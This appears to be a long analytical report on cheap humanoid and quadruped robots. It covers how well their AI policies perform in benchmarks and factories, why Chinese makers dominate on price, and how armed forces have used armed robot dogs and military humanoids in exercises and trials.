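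A robot does far better when its developers first train it for the task. In a second part of the study, Nguyen and colleagues gave each VLA 100 demonstrations of a task, recorded on the same robot in the same place, and then ran 25 trials. Over five tasks per robot, the best VLA succeeded 82 percent of the time on a cheap single arm, 84 percent on a research-grade arm and 94 percent on a pair of arms. But a model's success could vary widely between tasks. On the research-grade arm, LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer in all 25 trials but never put a marker in its holder. The evaluators stopped its trials on another drawer after one attempt, for safety.

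After the same preparation, none of the VLAs completed any of the five tasks on the Unitree G1, the humanoid in the study. On average, they met between 13 and 23 percent of the intermediate goals. People wearing a virtual-reality headset had recorded the 100 demonstrations of each task by steering the same type of robot, so the G1's body was not the main obstacle.

Other humanoid policies have managed more. *LocoManiLab* (2026) compared twelve that all used Nvidia's SONIC controller for balance, running 20 trials of each task in the training data and 10 of each new task. XR-1, the best on new tasks, succeeded 80.2 percent of the time on tasks in the training data and 25.2 percent on new ones. Kadam and Parsa review evidence of a similar weakness in VLAs more widely. Some have near-perfect benchmark scores but fail after small changes to the scene.

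Newer models lose less performance when the setting changes. *JEPA-WAM* (2026) reports ten runs of each of five tasks on a real robot, scored by how much of the task the robot completed. In a changed setting, the average score of π0 fell from 52 to 22.5 percent, while that of its successor, π0.5, fell only from 78 to 72.5 percent. The tasks were short and the changes fairly mild, so these scores don't show how well π0.5 would handle the range of things someone might ask for in an unfamiliar kitchen.

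A model's success rate is also hard to interpret without knowing the robot and the task. π0.5 was the best model on two of the robot types in RoboColosseum, but it averaged only 36 percent in *LM-X* (2026). *LM-X* used seven tasks, with 20 trials each, on four robots that were rare or absent in the models' original training data. GR00T N1.7 averaged 51 percent, and the paper's own model averaged 74 percent.

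Wang Xingxing, Unitree's founder, likewise told Xinhua that a robot's success rate can approach 100 percent with enough data and a controlled setting, but can drop sharply when the object or the surroundings change. Wang would call it a breakthrough if a robot could do about 80 percent of everyday tasks in an unfamiliar place from simple instructions, and expects this in two to three years at the earliest and ten at the latest. Wang has a commercial interest in optimism, but admitting that robots are still well short of this goes against that interest.

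### Work in factories

Factories suit today's robots because the objects, lighting and movements hardly change. Most published figures come from the companies that make or use the robots, and each figure usually covers a single job.

The electronics and car company Xiaomi has published some of the more detailed figures. Its humanoid fits nuts on a car production line, and its success rate rose from 90.2 to 98 percent in four months, according to Clubic's *Ce robot de Xiaomi travaille presque aussi bien qu'un humain en usine* (2026). With flexible parts, it succeeded 90 percent of the time. Parolari (2026), in *Xiaomi ha convertido su fábrica de coches eléctricos en una escuela*, reports a cycle time of 76 seconds and notes that people still have to step in. If the robot makes one attempt per cycle, it makes about 380 in an eight-hour shift. Someone would then have to correct about 37 failures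 per shift at a 90.2 percent success rate, or about 8 at 98 percent.

Xiaomi's latest robot worked an eight-hour shift for the first time this autumn, Gasgoo's *Xiaomi Discloses Dual-Line Robotics Progress* (2026) reported in November. Qué!'s *Los robots humanoides de Xiaomi ya trabajan 8 horas seguidas* (2026) says two robots shared the shift, and reports doubts about how much of what the company's video shows was autonomous.

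Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) gives a stronger figure for the G2, an industrial robot from PIABOT Robotics. The company says the robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours at an electronics manufacturer without an error. That result is still statistically compatible with a true error rate as high as about 1 in 760. On another line, a G2 cut threads in seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, while a worker takes about 18.

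Most published comparisons favour people. BMW has tried a humanoid from Figure at its plant in South Carolina, where it moves components from containers into trolleys. "They're still slower than humans," a BMW logistics executive told the New York Times, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026). The Chinese firm Aitu says its garment robots separate pieces of one type of fabric with 97 percent success. But in June its chief executive put their efficiency at 20 to 30 percent of a person's in 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026), whose reporter watched a prototype take ten seconds to bring a piece of cloth to the table. A robot that slow could still be worth buying, because if it ran day and night it would do the equivalent of five to seven hours of human work a day. Aitu expects it to pay for itself in about 18 months.

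Another limit is the work needed to prepare a robot for each new job. At a Siemens factory in Germany, engineers adapted π0.5 to put transparent bags of accessories into cardboard packages. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) reports that they gathered 2,535 recordings, about ten hours of data, for this task, collecting more whenever the robot failed in a new way. A factory can spread that effort over thousands of identical packages, but someone who wants a robot to search a particular building once would get only one use from it.

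### Why long tasks fail

Suppose a task has n steps, the robot succeeds at each with probability p, and one failure ruins the attempt. If failures are independent, the robot finishes the task with probability pⁿ.

| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |

If a robot succeeds 95 percent of the time at each step of a job, such as picking up a cup, it would complete a 20-step job only about one time in three. To complete that job 95 percent of the time, it would have to succeed at each step about 99.7 percent of the time, which means failing roughly one-twentieth as often.

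Retrying makes a robot much more likely to finish a long job. If it gets a second try at each failed step, with the same 95 percent chance of success, its success rate per step rises to 99.75 percent, and it finishes the 20-step job 95 percent of the time. But the robot has to notice the failure, and the failure has to be reversible. Trying again can fix a missed grasp on a towel but not a dropped glass. A second try is also less likely to work if the cause of the first failure persists, such as glare on a shiny handle.

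Results from simulated tests follow the pattern in the formula. In *X2Real* (2026), DreamZero, Nvidia's world-action model, completed 4.85 percent of its attempts but scored 34 out of 100 for progress, because it often got through the early steps and failed near the end. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026), every method failed every attempt to load a dishwasher, a task of 1,100 control steps.

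The organisers of the Beijing Games added 21 events this year to test this kind of work, including a firefighting exercise at a real fire station. Each robot had 30 minutes to identify two hazardous substances, close three valves, and find and use a fire extinguisher. Only three of the 12 teams that competed on 16 August finished, according to *23 humanoid robot teams compete in firefighting missions at 2nd WHRG* (Sun, 2026). It rained, and the changing light made it harder for the robots to recognise objects. UniX AI's team, which finished, had programmed its robot to try the extinguisher up to three times and stop if it saw white smoke. The Tiangong team's robot completed one of the three tasks, ten days before a Tiangong robot set the 100-metre record.

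The household event had 38 teams. Robots had to tidy a living room, fold clothes, and wash and hang laundry, and at some point a voice told them to stop, bring in a parcel and then resume. Tao (2026) reports in *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium* that if a person intervened even once, the organisers counted the whole run as remote control and halved its weighting. The Chinese company Galbot won this event and two others, and says its robots ran fully autonomously. Its founder told Zhang and colleagues that a household run took more than 20 minutes. So the best teams' robots can now complete long sequences of chores, at least in a setting the teams have prepared for, but winning doesn't show how often the same robot would succeed on an ordinary day.

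Demonstration videos are worse evidence, because the company chooses what to show. A robot that completes a 20-step task 36 percent of the time has a 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and one success is enough to make a video. The viewer usually can't tell how many attempts there were, whether the robot had practised in that room, or whether someone off camera was controlling it. A useful report would give the number of trials, failures and human interventions.

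### Batteries, loads, weather and radio links

Better software will not remove some limits, such as battery life. A G1 would need four full charges to work an eight-hour shift, Spot more than five, and a Go2 with the larger battery at least two. Wheeled robots don't necessarily last much longer. TianYi 2.0, which has a humanoid upper body on a wheeled base and competed in the work events, runs for a little over two hours.

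Quadrupeds can carry much more for their size than humanoids. Spot can carry about 40 percent of its own weight and the Go2 about half, while the G1's two arms together can hold only 11 to 17 percent. The comparison favors the quadrupeds a little, because a load is easier to carry on the back than at arm's length, but the arms are the reason to buy a humanoid. A quadruped without an arm can carry a camera or supplies through a building, but it can't turn a valve.

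Hands have to be delicate and durable. Aitu's general manager compared handling fabric to picking up tofu, which deforms under too much force and slips under too little. The company still has to change the robot's hands for different jobs. A hand that gripped something once for each of the G2's 2,283 tasks per shift would close more than half a million times in 250 shifts. Humanoids need hands for most of their work, so this wear affects them far more than it affects quadrupeds.

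Heat also builds up over a long shift. An electric motor warms whenever it produces torque, even if the joint is not moving, as when a robot stands still holding a box. 张 (2026) reports in *2056台机器人同场竞技 人形机器人赛场开始“上难度”* that the organisers of the Games monitored the robots' joint temperatures and battery levels throughout. Dust and reflections can confuse the cameras of either kind of robot, and so can rain, as the firefighting teams found. If a leg breaks, a quadruped may stay up, as HOUND did, but a humanoid would have to balance on the other leg.

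The organisers also built a dedicated 5G and Wi-Fi network for the robots, which a disaster site or a battlefield would not have. When the link fails, a legged robot can usually stay on its feet because its locomotion policy runs on board, but it may not be able to do anything else. In RoboColosseum, the models for handling objects ran on a laptop with a powerful graphics processor or on a remote server, so the robots needed a connection to use them. Quadrupeds also depend on a connection when a person steers them, but one that only has to follow a set route can carry more of what it needs on board.

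## Who makes cheap robots, and why are they cheap?

Almost all cheap humanoids and quadrupeds come from China. Unitree and its Shanghai rival AgiBot together shipped 55 to 75 percent of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026, depending on the estimate, and Unitree also dominates the quadruped market. As of August, no American company had mass-produced either kind of robot, according to Michael Martina of Reuters. However, American laboratories developed much of the design that made quadrupeds cheap.

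### The makers and their customers

Three market research firms counted humanoid shipments for the first half of 2026, and their figures differ for most companies. The figures appear in Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026), Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) and TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). The counts for American makers cover 2025. The consultancy Omdia put Figure, Agility and Tesla at 150 to 500 robots each, as Eurasia Magazine's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* reports. IDC counted only tens of robots from Figure and Agility and classed Tesla's robot as still in internal testing, according to FutureFive Australia.

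| Maker | Model | Type | List price | Units shipped | Main buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree | Go2 | quadruped | from $1,600 | over 18,000 quadrupeds of all models in 2025 | researchers, consumers, some police |
| Unitree | B series | large quadruped | under $100,000 | included above | Chinese power grids, chemical plants, steel mills |
| Unitree | G1 | humanoid | from $13,500 | over 5,500 humanoids of all models in 2025; 5,000 to 7,000 in first half of 2026 | researchers, schools, show organisers |
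| AgiBot | X2, G2 | humanoids (G2 on wheels) | — | 8,400 to 9,700 in first half of 2026 | entertainment hire firms, shops, factories |
| UBTech | Walker S | humanoid | — | about 1,000 humanoids in first half of 2026 | car and electronics makers |
| DEEP Robotics | industrial models | quadruped | — | about 600 by October 2025 | power companies, other industry |
| EngineAI | full-size model | humanoid | from $26,600 | 150 to 500 in 2025 | show organisers |
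| Boston Dynamics | Spot | quadruped | over $100,000 | — | factories, chip plants, police |
| Ghost Robotics | Vision 60 | quadruped | over $165,000 | about 1,000 in all | armed forces, government |
| Tesla | Optimus | humanoid | — | at most a few hundred in 2025 | Tesla itself |
| Figure | Figure 03 | humanoid | — | tens to 500 in 2025 | pilot customers such as BMW |
| Agility | Digit | humanoid | — | tens to 500 in 2025 | pilot customers |
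| Foundation | Phantom | humanoid | — | — | armed forces (intended) |

Chinese humanoids vary widely in price. Chan (2026) reports in *China builds 85% of the world’s humanoids robots for cheap at scale* that Matrix Robotics charges about $99,000 for its MATRIX-3, while some others in China cost less than $6,000. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* that the average price of a humanoid worldwide fell from about $37,000 to just under $30,000 in a year. Another of Koetsier's headlines calls a $3,555 humanoid "slow, basic, cheap".

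Few of these robots do factory work. IDC found that about 69 percent of humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres where people record movements to train robots, down from 83.8 percent a year earlier. Counterpoint Research puts manufacturing at 13 percent and logistics at 5 percent. Smart Analytics Global, whose figures TechRepublic reports, puts industrial and commercial uses at more than 70 percent. Differences in how the firms define categories probably explain much of the gap, since a robot that a shopping centre hires to dance could count as either commercial or entertainment.

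Robots are now doing these new jobs, but mostly in controlled places. Gasgoo reports that more than 300 AgiBot robots perform and guide visitors at a theme park in southern China, and that 100 give shoppers directions in ASDA stores. AgiBot's wheeled G2 tests tablets at a factory in Nanchang.

### Why estimates of China's share differ

News reports put China's share of humanoid shipments anywhere from 78 to 97 percent. Some of them are measuring different things.

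| Estimate by | Period | World shipments | Chinese makers' share | Chinese buyers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barclays | 2025 | — | about 85% | — |
| Morgan Stanley | 2025 | 13,000 to 16,000 | about 90% | — |
| IDC | first half of 2026 | nearly 25,000 | 95% | about 78% |
| Smart Analytics Global | first half of 2026 | about 19,100 | over 97% | over 85% |

Chan's 85 percent is the Barclays estimate for 2025, while the 95 percent in Koetsier's headline is IDC's for the first half of 2026, when Chinese makers were growing fast. The figures also vary because the share of robots made in China is confused with the share bought there. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) presents IDC's figure as the share that China shipped, but Koetsier's account of the same data shows that it is the share that Chinese customers bought.

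Banks' estimates of Chinese makers' share of humanoid robot shipments range from 85 to 95 percent, even for the same year. The Next Web's *China now builds almost every humanoid robot shipped worldwide* gives Morgan Stanley's estimate, which is in the middle of that range. Part of the difference may come from how researchers count American prototypes. If Figure, Agility and Tesla each shipped 150 to 500 robots, as Omdia estimated, together they accounted for 3 to 12 percent of a world total of 13,000. If each company supplied only a few dozen robots for pilots, and Tesla's own test machines are excluded, the American share falls below 2 percent.

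Researchers also disagree about what a humanoid is. IDC's 2025 total of nearly 18,000 includes machines with only a partly human-like design, according to Tarre (2026) in *Chinese vendors dominate humanoid robot market in 2025*. Outside counts can miss robots. Omdia counted 4,200 Unitree humanoids in 2025, but the company said it had shipped more than 5,500, CGTN (2026) reported.

The totals are much less certain than the shares. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports that a Chinese industry committee counted more than 40,000 humanoids from China in the first half of 2026, twice what Smart Analytics Global found for the whole world. Another Chinese industry group counted just over 30,000, according to *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). China is far ahead by all of these counts.

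### From the Mini Cheetah to the Go2

Cheap quadrupeds came out of research that the US military funded. Between 2010 and 2020 the Army financed a robotics alliance that included the University of Pennsylvania, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Boston Dynamics. In 2016, Martina reports, Pennsylvania researchers including Gavin Kenneally removed heavy central gearboxes and put motors in the robot's legs, which helped it sense and react to the ground. They built on work at an MIT laboratory that DARPA had funded. In 2019 that laboratory presented the Mini Cheetah, a small quadruped strong enough to do backflips.

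The programme published its findings openly to speed up progress in the field. Ben Katz, who helped develop the Mini Cheetah, described its actuators (the units that move each joint) in a master's thesis a few months before the robot's debut. Within six months he found Chinese companies selling copies on the shopping site AliExpress.

In his 2016 master's thesis at Shanghai University, Wang Xingxing called the MIT laboratory's contributions "pioneering", cited the Pennsylvania paper and explored changes that would speed up development. He listed defence, security, family and education as possible uses. Wang founded Unitree that year, after two months at the drone maker DJI, and the company released its first robot dog in 2017, according to The Wire China. Unitree had a quadruped before the Mini Cheetah appeared. But Katz told Martina that the dimensions of Unitree's later Go series, the one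 that sold in large numbers, matched the Mini Cheetah's almost "to the millimeter".

Martina found nothing underhanded in this. Joao Ramos, who worked at the MIT laboratory at the same time as Katz, said that Unitree copied the Mini Cheetah's shape, structure and design, but he gave the company all the credit for the "proper engineering" that turned the design into a working product it could mass-produce. Katz had decided against manufacturing the actuators because he thought there was no market for them, and he believes that robotics has advanced a lot because Chinese companies made them available. The American robotics researchers who spoke to Reuters wanted the government to help companies bring results to market sooner, and none of them wanted it to keep such work secret.

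Unitree says on its website that it independently developed its motors, reducers (gearboxes), controllers and some of its sensors. That is compatible with Katz's account, because a company can design its own motor to fit a published layout. Kenneally, who worked in the same line of research, founded Ghost Robotics, whose first customer was the command that oversees the US Navy SEALs.

### What makes them cheap

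Actuators account for 50 to 70 percent of the cost of a quadruped's parts, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues, so cheaper actuators lower the price more than any other saving. A gearbox with a ratio of N to 1 multiplies the motor's torque by N, but it also multiplies the motor's inertia, as measured at the joint, by N². With a ratio of 100 to 1, the impact when a leg hits the ground has to overcome 10,000 times the motor's inertia before the joint gives way, and the shock can break the gears. With a ratio of 8 to 1, the factor is 64, and the leg bends as a knee would. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that common gearboxes go up to 200 to 1, while Unitree's are often below 10 to 1.

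Low gearing saves money in several ways. The gears are simpler. The robot can estimate the force on its foot from the current in the motor, so it may not need separate force sensors. *Testimony Before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (Cheung, 2025) cites an estimate that these sensors can make up 15 percent of a humanoid's component costs. The robot can also do without harmonic drives, very precise gears for which one Japanese company holds about 80 percent of the international market. Tesla's Optimus uses 14 of them. But simple gears wear faster and develop play, and because low gearing multiplies torque less, a big robot needs heavy motors. The motors in Unitree's B2 weigh more than three times as much as the Go2's, and Knuhtsen and colleagues describe the larger models as prone to wobbling.

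Unitree makes many parts itself and can use much the same manufacturing and assembly processes across its range. It builds some of its lidar units and buys others from Chinese suppliers for a few hundred dollars each. A Western lidar unit can cost close to $2,000, more than an entire Go2.

Unitree's suppliers of motors, gears and actuators are also close by, clustered around its base in Hangzhou, and motor companies in Shenzhen compete fiercely on price and speed. Knuhtsen told The Wire China that components in the United States cost "multiples" of what they do in the Pearl River Delta, the industrial region that includes Shenzhen. More than half of the hundred most important suppliers of humanoid parts are Chinese, according to The Next Web. Chan reports a smaller estimate for whole robots from Morgan Stanley, which found that local parts helped make Chinese humanoids at least 20 percent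 cheaper than foreign ones on average.

A motor with little gearing needs strong permanent magnets to produce enough torque without becoming too large, and China dominates the refining of the minerals used in them. Chinese motor makers can therefore get a vital material at home, while their foreign competitors often have to import it from China. It is unclear how much this lowers the price of a robot.

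The value of state support is harder to estimate. The government made robotics a priority in its 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025, and subsidies, tax incentives and provincial grants followed, according to Cheung. The plan for 2026 to 2030 again puts robotics at the centre of industrial policy, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). The state also buys robots. Chinese buyers ordered more than 2 billion yuan ($295 million) of humanoids in 2025, and Morgan Stanley told the Associated Press, Chan's news agency, that many of the orders came from state-owned enterprises.

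Unitree's accounts suggest that it does not sell below cost. In 2025 it earned a profit of about $41 million on revenue of about $250 million. *宇树上市首份季报* (Z Finance, 2026) reports that its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the goods, was 58 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and 51 percent in the third. Government subsidies could still lower Unitree's costs by letting its suppliers charge less.

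Making robots in large numbers also lowers the cost of each one. In its peak season Unitree makes about 200 Go2s a day. If a company spends $10 million designing a robot and equipping a factory, that adds $10,000 to the cost of each robot if it makes 1,000 of them, but only about $560 if it makes 18,000. Low prices also attract researchers, who risk breaking robots when they test new control programs and can't easily afford to break a Spot. Many of them publish software that runs on Unitree's robots, which makes the robots more useful to other laboratories.

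### Is an American robot dog really 100 times dearer?

The Vision 60 sells for upwards of $165,000, about 103 times the Go2's $1,600. But the Go2 is a 15 kg robot that carries 7 or 8 kg, while Ghost Robotics builds the Vision 60 for surveillance and search in harsh conditions. Unitree's B series is a closer match to the Vision 60. The B1 is waterproof and can walk with a 20 kg load, and Unitree lists the series below $100,000 in the United States. The Vision 60 would cost only about 1.7 times as much as a B-series robot priced near that limit. Knuhtsen and colleagues likewise found that Unitree's high-end quadrupeds were at most 50 percent cheaper than Western ones.

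Buyers also tend to pay more than the lowest advertised price. The police in Topeka, Kansas, paid $5,360 for their first Unitree dog and $4,625.50 each for two more, according to The Wire China. The US Army earmarked more than $60,000 for four, or about $15,000 each. At that price, a Vision 60 would be roughly 11 times as expensive. Prices for American robots vary too, and the Los Angeles police acquired one from Boston Dynamics for $277,918.

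The price gap still limits which robots some customers can buy. A Topeka police spokesman said that companies such as Boston Dynamics had "a much better overall product" but that the department could not afford one. For a buyer who only needs to send a camera through a door, the extra strength and durability may not be worth the money.

### Unitree goes public

Unitree listed its shares in Shanghai on 19 August 2026. They sold for 150.80 yuan and reached 1,100 on the first day, according to Yicai Global's *Unitree Drops as Profit Shrinks 17%, R&D Expenses Surge 250%* (2026). They had fallen as low as 404 by 15 October and were at 666 two weeks later. On 26 October the price was 465 times the company's annual earnings per share, compared with an average of 38.5 for Chinese makers of general equipment. Investors were paying for future growth, which Unitree describes as uncertain.

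The listing raised about 5.9 billion yuan ($890 million) after costs. Unitree has set aside about 2 billion yuan for AI models, which Wang calls its largest area of investment. So far the company has been strongest in hardware and movement control. Its recent model UnifoLM-WLA-1.0 has 6 billion parameters and was trained on about 2,500 hours of real-robot data, a quarter of what Physical Intelligence used for π0 in 2024.

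That shift has reduced Unitree's profit. In the first results after the listing, third-quarter revenue rose 70 percent from a year earlier, to 665 million yuan, but net profit fell 17 percent as research spending more than tripled, to 19 percent of revenue. Unitree also faces strong competition from AgiBot, which had revenue of nearly 2 billion yuan in the first half of the year, compared with Unitree's 1.15 billion, according to Z Finance. AgiBot had built 20,000 humanoids in total by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026).

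### American robots, Chinese parts

Avoiding Chinese parts is expensive, and Ghost Robotics has found it difficult even with military customers. Kenneally told Martina that the company moved its motor supply from China to South Korea about two years ago but still struggles to replace Chinese magnets and some metal components. LIG, a South Korean defence company, bought 60 percent of Ghost for $240 million in 2024. Ghost is now considering production in Taiwan. Kenneally sees "absolutely no path forward" without allies, because the United States lacks the manufacturing capacity.

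Boston Dynamics reportedly allows no Chinese parts in Spot. This protects the company if China cuts off supply, but it rules out the cheap lidar and motors that help Unitree. An import ban like the one the US introduced in July can shield such a company from cheaper rivals at home, although it doesn't make the company's components cheaper.

Chinese makers also depend on foreign suppliers. In February 2025, Cheung listed advanced AI chips, torque sensors and harmonic drives (a type of gear) among the parts they still bought abroad. In 2022, Japanese and European companies held about 90 percent of China's market for planetary roller screws, which turn a motor's rotation into straight-line motion and are used in the thighs and arms of some humanoids. Chinese firms have been catching up in gears, with one supplier, Green Harmonic, holding about 26 percent of the domestic market for harmonic drives.

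Some products combine American and Chinese strengths. In June 2026 Nvidia presented a reference design for a humanoid, which other developers can use as a starting point. Its body came from Unitree, according to *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (Chan, 2026).

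## What have armed forces done with them?

Armed forces have mounted weapons on quadrupeds, used them in exercises and filmed the results for television. They have done much less with humanoids. In August 2026, Martina reported that armies had not yet widely deployed walking robots of either kind on battlefields. Those that have reached war zones have mostly scouted or carried supplies.

How much an event proves depends on who set it up. In a staged demonstration, the organiser chooses the ground, the script and the camera angles. In an exercise, soldiers have to work with the robot, but nobody is trying to destroy it. A purchase proves only that an armed force wanted the robot. A field trial tests the robot in conditions close to real use, and combat tests it against an enemy. Some events fit two categories, such as an exercise filmed as a demonstration.

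| Date | Who | What happened | Kind of event | Control of robot and weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Russian company | quadruped with a grenade launcher | staged demonstration | unclear |
| September 2023 | US Marines | rocket launcher on a Unitree Go1 | exercise | remote firing by a person |
| by March 2024 | Israel | quadrupeds scout in Gaza | use in a war zone | remote control; no weapon |
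| May 2024 | China | quadrupeds with rifles in Cambodia | exercise, with a display for the press | remote control |
| August 2025 | China | "robot wolf" attacks dummies | staged demonstration | unclear |
| October 2025 | China | robot wolves in a beach landing | exercise, filmed for television | remote control; one robot perhaps walked by itself |
| March 2026 | China | robot wolves in mock street fighting | exercise, filmed for television | robot locks on, person permits firing (maker's claim) |
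| by 2026 | Foundation, a US company | humanoid carries supplies and maps buildings in Ukraine | field trial (company's claim) | unclear; no weapon |
| December 2026 | Norinco, a Chinese arms maker | humanoid crawls and places a dummy charge | staged demonstration | a person's movements, at least part of the time |

### China's armed quadrupeds

In May 2024, Chinese troops took quadruped robots to Golden Dragon, a 15-day exercise in Cambodia with more than 2,000 troops, 760 of them Chinese. The remote-controlled robots carried automatic rifles on their backs, according to AFP's *China shows off robot 'dogs of war' in Cambodia drills* (2024). On the opening day, handlers showed journalists and senior officers the robots walking but did not demonstrate shooting.

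Stars and Stripes (2024) described two models in a Chinese military video of the exercise, a 15 kg scout and a 50 kg robot meant for breaching doors and for armed assaults. In the script of a state television report, CCTV+'s *Cambodia-China/Military Exercise/Robot Dog* (2024), a Chinese soldier said a robot dog could stand in for soldiers in urban combat training and "identify enemy and strike the target". The soldier was more likely describing what the robot and its operator do together than a robot that picks its own targets, since AFP described the armed robots as remote-controlled.

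Some of the robots on Chinese television are civilian models. Martina identified Unitree Go2s alongside Chinese troops, and a modified robot from Unitree's B1 series firing an assault rifle. The footage does not show who fitted the rifle or how the army got the robot.

Chinese state companies also build quadrupeds for combat, which they call robot wolves. Norinco, the country's biggest maker of land weapons, began research on them in 2020 and first exhibited them in late 2022, according to Asia News Network's *China's robotic wolves add more teeth to modern combat* (2026). Defense Mirror's *China Reveals Robot Wolves* attributes the 70 kg wolf shown at a 2024 air show to a different state company, China South Industries Group. The name may cover more than one design, so a figure from one news story may not apply to the robot in another.

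The wolves joined small drones in an exercise in July 2025, in which the drone pilots flew reconnaissance and mock suicide attacks from under camouflage. In August, the state broadcaster CCTV released a video of wolves climbing stairs, carrying heavy packs and attacking dummies. According to AFP's *Dogs of war* (2025), CCTV said that the wolves could hit targets precisely from up to 100 metres away. The claim comes from state media, and dummies are easy targets because they don't move or shoot back. CCTV also said that in a war, a lead robot would gather information on targets while others in the pack fired or carried ammunition. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that the display was partly meant to instil pride at home and intimidate adversaries abroad.

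The most discussed Chinese footage came from an October 2025 landing exercise by a unit of the 72nd Group Army, part of the command that would probably run any operation against Taiwan. FDD's *State Television Shows Chinese Military Using LiDAR-Equipped Robotic "Wolves"* (2025), a brief from a Washington think tank, describes robotic wolves crossing sand and obstacles on a mock beach and firing to make the defenders take cover. Another wolf brought ammunition to a soldier with a rocket launcher. None carried wounded soldiers, although ground robots increasingly do this in Ukraine.

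Accounts differ on whether people were controlling the wolves. The Jerusalem Post called them autonomous. FDD's brief says that people directed the ones on the beach by remote control. It adds that in a separate clip, a wolf seemed to be using its lidar to lead a column of soldiers along a road by itself before giving covering fire. Even if that wolf was navigating autonomously, the clip doesn't establish that it also chose what to shoot.

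The brigade's commander, Wang Rui, said that the robot wolves absorb the first enemy fire, opening a safe corridor for the infantry. An exercise can't test this properly, because the defenders are not trying to win. Whether the tactic works would depend on how many robots survive long enough to draw fire, and on whether the defenders shoot at them instead of waiting for the troops. *PR Video Of The Day* (2025), a hobbyist's post on China Defense Blog, called the television report a dramatised depiction and doubted how closely it resembled a real operation.

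In March 2026, CCTV broadcast footage of robot wolves practising street fighting. TVB News' *China unveils latest generation of robot wolves in urban combat* (2026) put their number at more than 100 and described them as mass-produced. If that is right, the army has moved beyond a handful of prototypes, though the number is still small compared with the 18,000 quadrupeds that Unitree sold in 2025.

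Norinco is now offering three models to foreign buyers, one for attack, one for reconnaissance and one for supplies. According to the company's sales claims, reported by Asia News Network, a wolf can carry 25 kg, operate for at least two hours on a battery and reach 15 km/h. The claimed load is nearly twice Spot's, and the claimed step height of 30 cm is the same. The advertised weapons include automatic rifles, grenade launchers and very small missiles.

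Norinco says its robot wolves map their surroundings, plan a route and lock on to a target, then send information to a human controller and wait for permission to shoot. The rifle-carrying robots in Cambodia left more to the operator. A controller handling one robot can study its pictures before approving a shot, while one who gets requests from ten robots at once has less time to check each. China's defence ministry said in March 2026 that AI weapons should remain under human control, Reuters reported, but that could describe either arrangement.

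### China's humanoids

The best evidence on military humanoids in China is the Reuters review of 7 September 2026. It covered 100 or more documents, which show interest starting to build in 2024. That year the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), the PLA's leading research institution, helped host a forum with a session on military humanoids. In June 2025 NUDT held a competition in which robots simulated an infiltration behind enemy lines by entering an area, mapping it and locating targets. The scenario for another event was robots checking identities and patrolling military bases. Two months later, researchers at an NUDT test centre published a study of robots helping troops clear a building, using equipment that the researchers thought could exist in five to ten years.

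The PLA has also tried to buy humanoids. In May 2025 it invited bids for one robot, including installation and training. Four months later, a notice with an NUDT email address requested a system for humanoid perception and dexterous handling. Reuters could not find out whether anyone won either contract.

In June 2026 the PLA set aside about $300,000 for a system to gather training data for humanoids. The system would label camera images, radar readings and recordings of movement, and note which kinds of ground the robots could cross. The same money would buy about 22 of Unitree's cheapest G1s, so this is a small research project. An army that wants humanoids for military tasks may have to collect its own data, because robots handle objects badly in places they were not trained for, and companies that record people folding shirts or packing boxes have little reason to record them opening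 ammunition crates or climbing through a ship's hatch.

Wang Yonghua, a researcher at China's Academy of Military Sciences, wrote in November 2025 that humanoids had unsolved problems in movement, perception and intelligence. Wang nevertheless expected them to "stream onto the battlefield" if there were technical breakthroughs, lower costs and mass production. Two days after the Beijing robot games ended in August 2026, the PLA's newspaper urged researchers to move new technology from laboratories to military training grounds faster.

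Reuters found no evidence of an armed humanoid in an operational Chinese unit. It relied largely on notices, studies and company materials, so it might have missed a secret unit. But a large deployment would need contracts, maintenance and training, which would be hard to keep entirely out of the records.

The arms industry has built prototypes. Norinco exhibited Fuxi, a full-size humanoid, at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026. According to a company release reported in People's Daily Online's *NORINCO to debut Fuxi special-purpose humanoid robot* (2026), Fuxi can stand guard, identify people, raise an alert, patrol and scout in all weather. Norinco also says the robot can copy an operator's movements in real time through "external avatar", a remote-control system the company designed for humanoids of around 90 kg. In a planned demonstration, several Fuxis were to inspect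 a city at night, which is closer to security work than to infantry work.

Remote control avoids the hardest problem, getting the robot to understand its surroundings, because a person does that instead. But each robot needs its own operator to act out its movements, and a jammed radio link would stop the work.

The Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), a state aircraft maker, exhibited a 1.8-metre humanoid at the same conference. Its staff said two or three of these robots could load a missile onto an aircraft, a job that normally takes four to six people. People's Daily Online's *Chinese firms showcase robots' potential in aviation, security and military applications* (2026) also reports AVIC's figure of 15 kg for the load each robot can handle. Three robots could therefore lift 45 kg, about half the weight of a typical short-range air-to-air missile, so they would need a hoist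 or a trolley. AVIC says it has also tested the robot as a pilot, but only in a simulator.

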